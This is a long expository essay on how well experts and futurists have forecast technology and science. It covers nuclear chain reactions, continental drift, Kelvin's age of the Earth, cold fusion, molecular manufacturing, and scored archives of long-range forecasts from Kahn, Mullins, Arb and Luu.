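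Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read a report of the speech in London and kept thinking about it. He later said that the answer came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row, though BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice with slightly different details. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron could split one nucleus, the two neutrons released could split two more, and the number of splits would keep doubling. After about 80 doublings, it would match the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation assumed that the experimenter had to use energy to supply a projectile for every reaction, but in a chain reaction the experimenter supplies only the first. According to Europhysics News (2011), Rutherford's remark was true of a single reaction.

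But Szilard didn't know which element would work, and his early guesses were bad. He first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, which would have been far too inefficient to work, and told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". He then favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Next he tried indium, and after ruling it out he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction.

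That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. When the news reached California, Robert Oppenheimer gave what he thought was a proof that this was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power stations and bombs. Szilard sent the Admiralty a telegram to save his patent.

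Even then, a chain reaction was uncertain. Enrico Fermi, who had led the study of neutrons in Rome before moving to New York, thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons, according to AIP, the physics publisher. When Szilard urged him to keep the work secret, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi then explained there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if they might die of it.

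Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found some in one afternoon. Teams in Paris and New York soon estimated that each split released an average of 2 to 3.5 neutrons (the true average is about 2.5). On 2 December 1942 Fermi's own team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago.

Fermi's 10% gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but one outcome can't show that it was unreasonable in January 1939. He at least gave a specific probability, and he went on to do the experiments that could prove him wrong. Rabi's answer also separates the question of whether something will probably happen from the easily confused question of whether it is likely enough to prepare for.

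It is harder to say what the experts as a group believed. Rabi and several others backed Rutherford in 1933. Einstein reportedly called the effort fruitless the next year, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, had long expected success, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he received his Nobel Prize in 1935. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave perhaps the most useful answer in 1934, because he named the discovery that would change the forecast, though he gave no date. He said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that if someone found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set".

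Rutherford was less certain than his most famous sentence suggests. In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, he was talking only about "the means at present at our disposal", although in another version of the speech he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy commercially. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that the research might one day matter to the country, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could produce them cheaply. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw a terrible weapon coming and deliberately played it down. Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to irritation with wild speculation. If Jenkin is right, the speech is poor evidence about expert forecasting, because Rutherford wasn't giving his real forecast.

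He also argued from the age of the Earth, writing to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 Frisch similarly took the existence of uranium deposits as a sign that chain reactions couldn't happen. This is a kind of outside view, and it was weak because the relevant arrangement, with very pure materials stacked so as to slow the neutrons down, had not occurred in nature. A natural chain reaction had in fact occurred under rarer conditions. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained one about two billion years ago, without destroying the planet.

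### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and matching rock formations and fossils of the same plants and reptiles turn up on continents that an ocean now separates. Many geologists explained the fossils by supposing that land once connecting the continents had sunk. Most rejected continental drift, and in 1944 the American geologist Bailey Willis called it "a fairytale" (quoted in O'Hara 2018, *Continental Drift*).

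The weak point of Wegener's theory was its account of what made the continents move. He noticed that great mountain ranges tend to lie along the western edges of continents, like the Andes, or along the edges nearest the equator, like the Himalayas. According to *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s*, he reasoned that if mountains crumple up at the front of a moving continent, the continents must be moving west and towards the equator, so he looked for forces that push in those directions. The Earth's rotation produces a slight force away from the poles, and the pull of the Sun and Moon might produce a westward drag. Other scientists calculated that the rotational force was far too weak to move a continent, as Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics* recounts, and they rejected the tidal force as well. Wegener accepted that his forces were inadequate, writing in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory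 has not yet appeared," according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

The calculations ruled out the two forces as causes of continental drift, but they didn't explain the evidence from fossils, rocks and coastlines. People often have good reason to believe that something happens before they know how. Naval surgeons knew that lemons prevented scurvy long before anyone isolated vitamin C. The lack of a known cause should have lowered geologists' confidence in drift, but it didn't justify dismissing the idea.

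Historians disagree about how much the missing mechanism mattered. Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, denies that it was the reason American geologists rejected the theory. In her account, summarised in Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, accepting the theory would have meant giving up working methods they trusted and that had produced results. Many also held a view of how the crust floats on the material beneath it that they couldn't easily reconcile with moving continents. This makes the failure one of consensus more than of physics, because specialists judged a new idea by how well it fitted the way they already worked.

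Opinion also varied by region. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists as the point when the case seemed closed in North America, while a fraction of European scientists kept investigating and a larger fraction of those working in Europe's colonies came to accept drift. The historian Henry Frankel attributes this difference to the rocks each group studied. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the usual account, arguing that the symposium didn't turn Americans against Wegener and that its papers didn't justify rejecting every form of continental movement. Either way, a poll of American geologists in 1930 would have found near-unanimous opposition to drift, but their errors were far from independent.

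In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks began to settle whether the continents had moved. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. Rocks of the same age from different continents pointed to different magnetic poles, and the poles lined up only if the continents had moved. Studies of the sea floor in the 1960s then led to plate tectonics, which Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties* calls quite different from Wegener's theory. Continents ride on plates that also carry ocean floor, rather than ploughing through it as Wegener had imagined. He also thought that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, whereas the North Atlantic widens by only a few centimetres. Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the cause and speed, and a forecast of a new machine can be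 right about the outcome and wrong about the same two things.

### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Opponents of continental drift found it hard to believe that solid rock could flow. The engineer John Perry had explained how it might in 1895, while correcting Lord Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from how quickly temperature rises with depth. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter retrace the calculation in American Scientist (2007). Kelvin assumed that the Earth started out equally hot throughout and that its surface then stayed cool. The outermost rock loses heat first, and as the cool layer thickens, the temperature rises more gradually with depth. Measuring that rise in a mine therefore makes it possible to work out how long the Earth has been cooling, much as a pathologist estimates the time of death from a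 body's temperature.

If T is how much hotter the Earth began than its surface, κ is the thermal diffusivity of rock (how quickly temperature changes spread through it) and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth, then after a time t:

G = T / √(πκt), and so t = T² / (πκG²)

Take T = 3,900 K, κ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s and G = 0.037 K/m:

t = 3,900² / (π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.037²) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 93 million years

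Halving the temperature gradient, G, would quadruple the estimated age, and measurements of G varied considerably from place to place, so Kelvin gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Better measurements wouldn't have corrected his estimate, since today's best values still give 24 million to 96 million years. For his method to yield the true age, the temperature would have to rise by only about 5 degrees per kilometre of depth, instead of 37.

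Kelvin was also confident because his calculation for the Sun agreed with his estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated that the energy released as the Sun's matter fell together under gravity could keep it shining for at most 100 million years. He later lowered his estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years.

The geologists Kelvin was arguing with had no better figure. Many of them treated the Earth's age as practically unlimited. In 1867 Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he would happily allow ten billion years, and that he and the physicists could not follow each other's reasons. The geologists' later numerical estimates were often at least as wrong as Kelvin's. Kelvin helped them by insisting that the Earth has a finite age and that they should try to calculate it.

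John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but disputed his assumption that heat moves through the Earth's deep interior as slowly as through surface rock. Perry argued that if the interior could flow, even very slowly, it would stay mixed and keep carrying heat to the base of a thin solid crust. The steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would then last for billions of years.

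A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a solid lid of thickness L covers a well-mixed interior, in a planet of radius R. The time the interior takes to cool from T₀ to T₁, both measured above the surface temperature, is:

t = (LR / 3κ) × ln(T₀ / T₁)

With a lid 50 km thick, the first factor is about 2.8 billion years. A rise of 0.037 K per metre across that lid makes the interior 1,850 K hotter than the surface today. Cooling to that point from 3,900 K takes 0.75 × 2.8, or about 2.1 billion years. Perry's own model allowed ages of up to two or three billion years. In Kelvin's version, only the outer 100 km or so had lost much heat after 93 million years. One false assumption had cut the surface off from nearly all the planet's heat, an error that care with the rest of the calculation could not correct.

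Perry tried to persuade Kelvin in private and published in *Nature* only after that failed. Kelvin's reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, addressed a different version of the argument, in which hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. Experiments did not support that version. Kelvin also knew from the tides that much of the Earth's interior is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have accepted this easily, because he liked to demonstrate the same behaviour with shoemaker's wax. He would float corks on water, cover them with a layer of wax and put bullets on top. A year later the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom.

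The American Scientist article shows that Kelvin's estimate for the Earth would hardly have changed if he had known about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so the popular explanation for his mistake is wrong. If heat moved only by conduction, the surface would receive radioactive heat only from the outermost 100 km, about 5% of the mantle's volume. His estimate for the Sun did fail because of an unknown energy source, nuclear fusion, so two calculations that seemed to confirm each other were wrong for different reasons.

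Kelvin's range allowed for errors in his measurements but not for an error in his model. Someone 90% sure that the model was right should have left up to 10% probability for ages well outside that range. First-principles reasoning failed here, although Perry used better first-principles reasoning to find the flaw more than half a century before radiometric dating settled the Earth's age. Most geologists and biologists welcomed Perry's conclusion without following his argument. England, Molnar and Richter think that if these scientists had followed it, they would have found it hard to keep insisting that continents can't move.

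### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, two respected electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode. The cell seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could produce, and they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

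Nuclear theory strongly contradicted Fleischmann and Pons's claim. Nuclei repel one another and fuse only if they come extremely close. The physicists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that the two nuclei in a molecule of deuterium would fuse at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second. At that rate, a cloud of deuterium as heavy as the Sun would produce about three fusions a year, and nuclei in palladium normally sit further apart than they do in the molecule. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the usual way, about half of the reactions also release a neutron. Fusion that produces one watt of heat should therefore release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give someone standing a metre away a lethal dose within about an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and they reported millions of times too few neutrons to account for the heat they claimed.

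Theory alone might not have been reason enough to reject the claim, since Kelvin's critics had also faced an impressive calculation. But the claim was easy to test, and laboratories around the world started building cells within days. Some announced success, including researchers at Georgia Tech, who reported neutrons but withdrew the result when they found that their detector was responding to heat. Physicists at MIT showed that the Utah team had misidentified its published gamma-ray signal. Careful attempts at Caltech, at MIT and at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre, found neither the heat nor the radiation. By November a US Department of Energy panel had concluded that the evidence wasn't convincing, and a second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion. In 2019 a Google-funded group reported that several years of new attempts had found no evidence of the effect. A small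 community still reports unexplained heat, but nobody has published a procedure that reliably produces it in other laboratories.

Critics told both Wegener and the Utah chemists, Fleischmann and Pons, that no known mechanism could do what they claimed. Sceptics could examine Wegener's fossils for themselves, but other researchers tended not to find the heat reported from the Utah cells. Szilard's neutrons are a better comparison than the fossils, because separate teams in New York and Paris found them within weeks. Fleischmann and Pons were experts in electrochemistry, but much of their case depended on measuring radiation, where they had far less practice than the physicists checking their work.

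### Drexler, Smalley and molecular manufacturing

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions and so build almost any object, including copies of themselves. He set out the physics in a longer technical book in 1992. The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued over whether such a machine is physically possible.

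Smalley had two objections to assemblers, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the site, and its fingers, also made of atoms, wouldn't all fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of moving into place. Drexler answered that no one had proposed such fingers. Atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs to position only the molecule. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

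Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper. If Drexler's machine used tools like these, it couldn't build a radio or a laser. If it worked without water, Smalley asked what the new chemistry was. Drexler replied that his design contained no enzymes or living cells. It was a tiny factory in which conveyors brought molecules together in chosen positions, and he calculated that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as a computer. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought the reactions anyone could control this way would make "a very, very short list".

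Drexler and Smalley's main disagreement was over the length of that list, and neither could settle it by argument. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can follow instructions and build complicated things, but they don't show that a dry factory could make diamond or steel. Smalley's objections show that the chemistry would be difficult, but not that it is impossible. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote soon afterwards that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since his technical book came out. That is a fair point against Smalley, but Drexler's design still hasn't been tested.

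In 2006 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a review that Congress had requested. The reviewers sided with neither man. They accepted that theoretical calculations about such systems were possible, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would work, how fast they would run or how often they would go wrong. They recommended funding experiments that would connect the models to physical results.

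Chemists and physicists have since built some of the pieces. In 2008 researchers in Japan used mechanical force alone to swap individual atoms between a microscope tip and a surface, and spelled out the chemical symbol for silicon. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a small molecular machine that travels along a strand and joins amino acids in order, as a ribosome does, though far more slowly. Biochemists now design new proteins by computer. Most of this work takes place in solution, where Smalley thought precise chemistry belonged, but Drexler's second letter had also proposed starting with molecular machines in solution and building up from them. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or anything close to a desktop factory.

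Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, took Drexler's side and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and to clean up the environment. No such technology existed by late 2026. Its supporters can reply that governments never paid for a serious attempt, and Drexler complained at the time that claims of impossibility were holding the work back. Smalley had a motive of his own, because he feared that talk of self-copying machines would frighten the public away from nanotechnology. The lack of an assembler is therefore evidence against the forecasts of when it would arrive, but little evidence about whether one is possible. Drexler ended his open letter with Smalley's own saying that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible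 is probably wrong. The record so far fits the first half of that saying, while the second half is unresolved.

### The cases nobody retells

Kelvin's case is enough to show one way a method can fail, which is by reasoning correctly from a false premise. But famous cases can't show how often a method fails, because people choose which ones to remember. Popular histories tend to leave out correct predictions, such as those of the physicists who told inventors in 1903 that their perpetual-motion machines wouldn't work.

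Selective retelling can make experts seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose experts declare 1,000 proposals unworkable and are right about 950 of them, and writers retell half of the mistakes but only one in a hundred of the correct verdicts. The familiar stories will then include 25 mistakes and 9 or 10 correct verdicts. A reader who counts them will conclude that experts are wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

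Dissenters benefit from the same selection. Wegener is famous, but few people can name any of the many others whose theories geologists rightly rejected in the same decades. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* reports Oreskes's complaint that critics of climate science rely on a mythology of the lone genius. In her own account of the shift to plate tectonics, she emphasises collective work that ended in expert agreement.

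Informal impressions of the record conflict, perhaps because people remember different predictions. In the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record*, the original poster thought that educated opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become feasible, and that futurists judged feasibility better but expected things too soon. One reader cited a book that he took to show that most predictions fail whoever makes them, more often from optimism than from caution. Another warned that anyone who doesn't choose old predictions systematically will end up with the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

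Retelling also changes the cases. Rutherford enjoyed describing a lecture he gave in 1904 with the elderly Kelvin in the audience. In his telling, Kelvin glared at him until Rutherford credited him with limiting the Earth's age only "provided no new source of heat" was found. Rutherford then announced that radium was that source. The American Scientist article suggests that this anecdote helped to fix the wrong explanation of Kelvin's error in scientists' minds for a century. It turned a lesson about checking assumptions into one about unforeseeable discoveries, which flatters Kelvin more but helps forecasters less. Measuring how often each method fails requires a list of forecasts that nobody picked for their outcomes. Some researchers try to assemble one by scoring whole archives of old predictions.

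## Scored archives of old long-range forecasts

To score an archive, a researcher takes every checkable forecast from an old book or report, including the dull ones, and compares each with what happened. Reported success rates for forecasts made roughly ten to fifty years ahead range from 3% to 89%. Forecasters differ in skill, but much of that range comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a success.

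### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how the list turned out. Eight judges with backgrounds in various sciences rated each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" An item passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

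About 45% of the forecasts passed. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. They disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

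Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and that anyone could see this in 1967. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that progress through steady work is easier to predict than new insight. But Albright offered the explanation after seeing which fields did well, so it needs testing on other forecasts.

Luke Muehlhauser (2017), a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, accepted Albright's scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 mean probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the items on the main list should have been above 83%. If Kahn and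 Wiener gave each of them 90%, their Brier score was:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.45

Someone who said 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser concludes that the forecasters were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the book doesn't make clear how far it was meant as a forecast. Overconfidence is also a separate fault from ignorance. A list on which 45% of the items come true could be very informative if most people would have expected 10%, but nobody asked people at the time what they expected.

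### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar divide between fields in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of 2020 technology from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit for those that were half right. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one in the field, even experimentally.

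The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap supports Albright's finding that information technology is easier to forecast, but doesn't explain why.

The overall figure is harder to interpret, because the scoring was generous in several ways. Some statements were safe, such as the prediction that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform, so one of them had to be right. Major weapons programmes also commonly take about twenty years from concept to service, so a well-informed author in 1996 could have learned a good deal about 2020 from projects already under way. Kott and Perconti regret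 that they couldn't count the technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted.

They deleted the hedges, which could have hurt a careful author's score. "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020".

Kott and Perconti also report higher figures of 81%, counting every statement that was at least half right, and 89%, counting every statement that pointed towards a promising and active area of research. But by the second standard, a forecast of commercial fusion power could have counted as a success in almost any decade since the 1950s.

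### Marking the date

Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) got far worse results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of the forecasts that Fye et al. checked succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% succeeded at longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so one made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

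This rule explains part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain sensor by 2020, and the sensor went on sale in 2008. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong, because 2008 falls outside their window of 2013 to 2027.

Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess". Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), a philosophy paper on whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, quotes this finding as evidence of how hard long-term forecasting is. Whether it is good evidence depends on how the random guesses are made.

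Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, spells this out for a later study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned and which used the same 30% rule. Mullins imagines a guesser who picks a horizon of anything from 1 to 36 years, for an event that is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59. For a horizon of t years the allowed window is 1 + 0.6t years wide, and the average horizon is 18.5 years, so:

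chance of success = (1 + 0.6 × 18.5) / 59 ≈ 21%

The 59 years are the longest horizon plus the largest error that remained after Mullins removed the outliers. If the event could fall anywhere in a century, the guesser would succeed only 12% of the time, and a forecaster who was right 14% of the time would beat chance. The guesser also has an unfair advantage, because the events in this calculation always happen eventually, while real forecasters are marked wrong for predicting things that have not happened, such as human hibernation. In a 2019 survey of this research for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that he found neither study's random guess convincing.

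Mullins took 769 forecasts, all for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Their authors included the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, and their subjects ranged from population to energy. Mullins and her colleagues could check 435 of the forecasts, and 35% of those had succeeded. Accuracy hardly changed with the horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years.

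The 2013 study found a steep fall after ten years. Mullins was an author of both studies, and both used the same rule, yet long-term technology forecasts succeeded 14% of the time in one and 37% in the other. The obvious remaining difference is the choice of documents. A reader who knew only one of these studies would form a firm and possibly wrong idea of how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead.

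### Experts against trend lines

Mullins also sorted the forecasts by the method behind them. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

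If each forecast counts as a separate test, the gap between experts and quantitative trends is much too large to be luck, so this at first seems to be strong evidence against experts. Mullins adds that the team's earlier work on technology forecasts had also found quantitative methods the most accurate.

But almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 RAND Corporation study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Their panels tried to predict when developments such as general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases would occur. The trend forecasts included United Nations projections of urban population, which is much easier to forecast. The sixty expert answers also came from one exercise in one year, so they are far from independent tests. Accuracy varied just as widely among documents that used the same method. Among the quantitative trend reports, NASA's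 *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right, while a UN report on agriculture got 2 of 10.

Mullins's results don't show that experts beat an uninformed guess, although the summary states that every method does. With outliers excluded, the experts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Mullins tested whether the experts were significantly worse than guessing and found that they weren't, but that isn't evidence that they were better.

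The experts' timing errors are more informative. Of the 58 expert forecasts left after outliers were removed, only 19 described something that had happened at all. Those 19 things arrived about six years earlier than predicted, on average, but the experts were wrong to expect much of the rest. Mullins also concludes that long-term forecasts in general are as likely to be early as late, but this calculation can include only events that have happened. It leaves out forecasts of things that still don't exist, which were too optimistic about the date.

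Another group of experts had a much higher success rate. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. In 1981 the experts forecast that nine developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and that nine others wouldn't. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72%) proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 5% of the time. But these were yes-or-no questions, which are easier than predicting a date, so comparing this result with the RAND panels' 16% reveals little about which experts were better.

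None of these studies isolates inside-view reasoning. Experts on a panel may use every kind of reasoning, and a computer model of the world economy combines extrapolated trends with its builders' causal theories. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to record how each forecaster reasoned and have people using different methods answer the same questions. Kott and Perconti declined to compare their five sources, partly because one was a novel and they had discarded another author's discussion of his uncertainties.

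### Were the futurists "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. When sceptics asked how well past thinkers had done at this sort of prediction, he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were famous for their stories, not for successful forecasts.

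Arb searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction for predictions and hired contractors to help score them. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts for predictions that looked thirty or more years ahead. The last column gives the success rate when every ambiguous case and near miss is counted as a failure.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without these | Success rate with these as failures |
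|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, and even some of his successes are suspect because he made contradictory predictions. For example, he predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

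Arb's scorers also rated how far each prediction departed from what people believed at the time. Among the more daring predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. These ratings are a rough substitute for a baseline, but the scorers had to guess decades later what had once seemed daring. Karnofsky concedes that he has no clear standard for "fine". In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

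Dan Luu, a programmer, reached a much harsher verdict in a 2022 essay. He drew his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among the forecasters he could score properly, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

Luu thinks Arb should have counted near misses as misses. As the table shows, counting every doubtful case as a failure would lower Asimov's score by only nine percentage points. A more serious problem is what Arb accepted as a prediction. Its scorers marked as right a statement that something "may well" happen, which can't be wrong. They also gave credit for predicting that an existing trend would continue, such as the damage from pollution becoming more apparent. Luu would have scored fewer statements and judged more of them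 strictly.

Kurzweil's record shows how much such choices can change a score. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, scored him at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu marked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct. One of the failures was a prediction that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s. Phones can do this now, so a scorer who cared only about the direction of change might have counted it as correct.

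Karnofsky and Luu disagree even about how to read the same ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, though the predictions look inaccurate on either reading. Stuart Armstrong had asked volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52% were flatly false, and Luu says that Karnofsky took 12% to be true. Luu objects that these are shares of all the ratings pooled, although volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true, and the share that were flatly false fell to about 30%. But averaging also distorts the results, because any disagreement between volunteers moves a prediction towards the middle of the scale.

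The two verdicts differ partly because of the scoring rules and partly because the two men were describing different people. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still do much better than his futurists if he removed the near misses. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts are hopeless, and a record of 40% on fairly specific predictions suggests that they aren't. Luu, by contrast, wanted to know whether to rely on people who confidently describe a transformed world, and his evidence is a good reason not to. Both were also arguing about present-day AI forecasts, Karnofsky in their favour and Luu against them.

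Luu's essay comes closest to a defence of the expert's inside view. He found that poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and understood the subjects only superficially. The better forecasters knew their field in detail and judged their own mistakes severely. His main examples of better forecasters are Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of nine predictions about software right, and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, who predicted in internal memos that the web browser would become a platform to rival Windows.

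This evidence is suggestive, but Luu acknowledges that he chose these people from memory because they had been accurate. Most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead, and the Microsoft memos gave no dates that could be scored. Detailed knowledge also did not guarantee accuracy. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft and had just as much information, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

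### One forecast, three scores

In his survey for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts. His first reason is that their wording is often vague. For example, experts in the 1964 RAND study predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament".

If this means any rocket weapon that a soldier can carry, armies already had one, because the bazooka dates from 1942. The forecast was then correct about what soldiers would carry in 1984, but it required no foresight. If it was meant to predict when such a weapon would first appear, it was wrong by 42 years, and the 30% rule allowed only six. The experts may instead have meant something new, such as a rocket gun to replace the rifle, in which case they were wrong because armies went on issuing rifles. Mullins apparently scored the forecast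 as a prediction of first appearance, since the list of outliers includes a 1964 forecast for 1984 with an arrival date of 1942. Its error is the largest in the collection.

Precise wording helps, but the scorer still has to choose a rule for judging the forecast. Someone predicted in 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong about the level in 2000 but only five years off on the date, well within the 30% allowance. The Open Philanthropy survey criticizes Mullins for treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and says this produced some strange verdicts.

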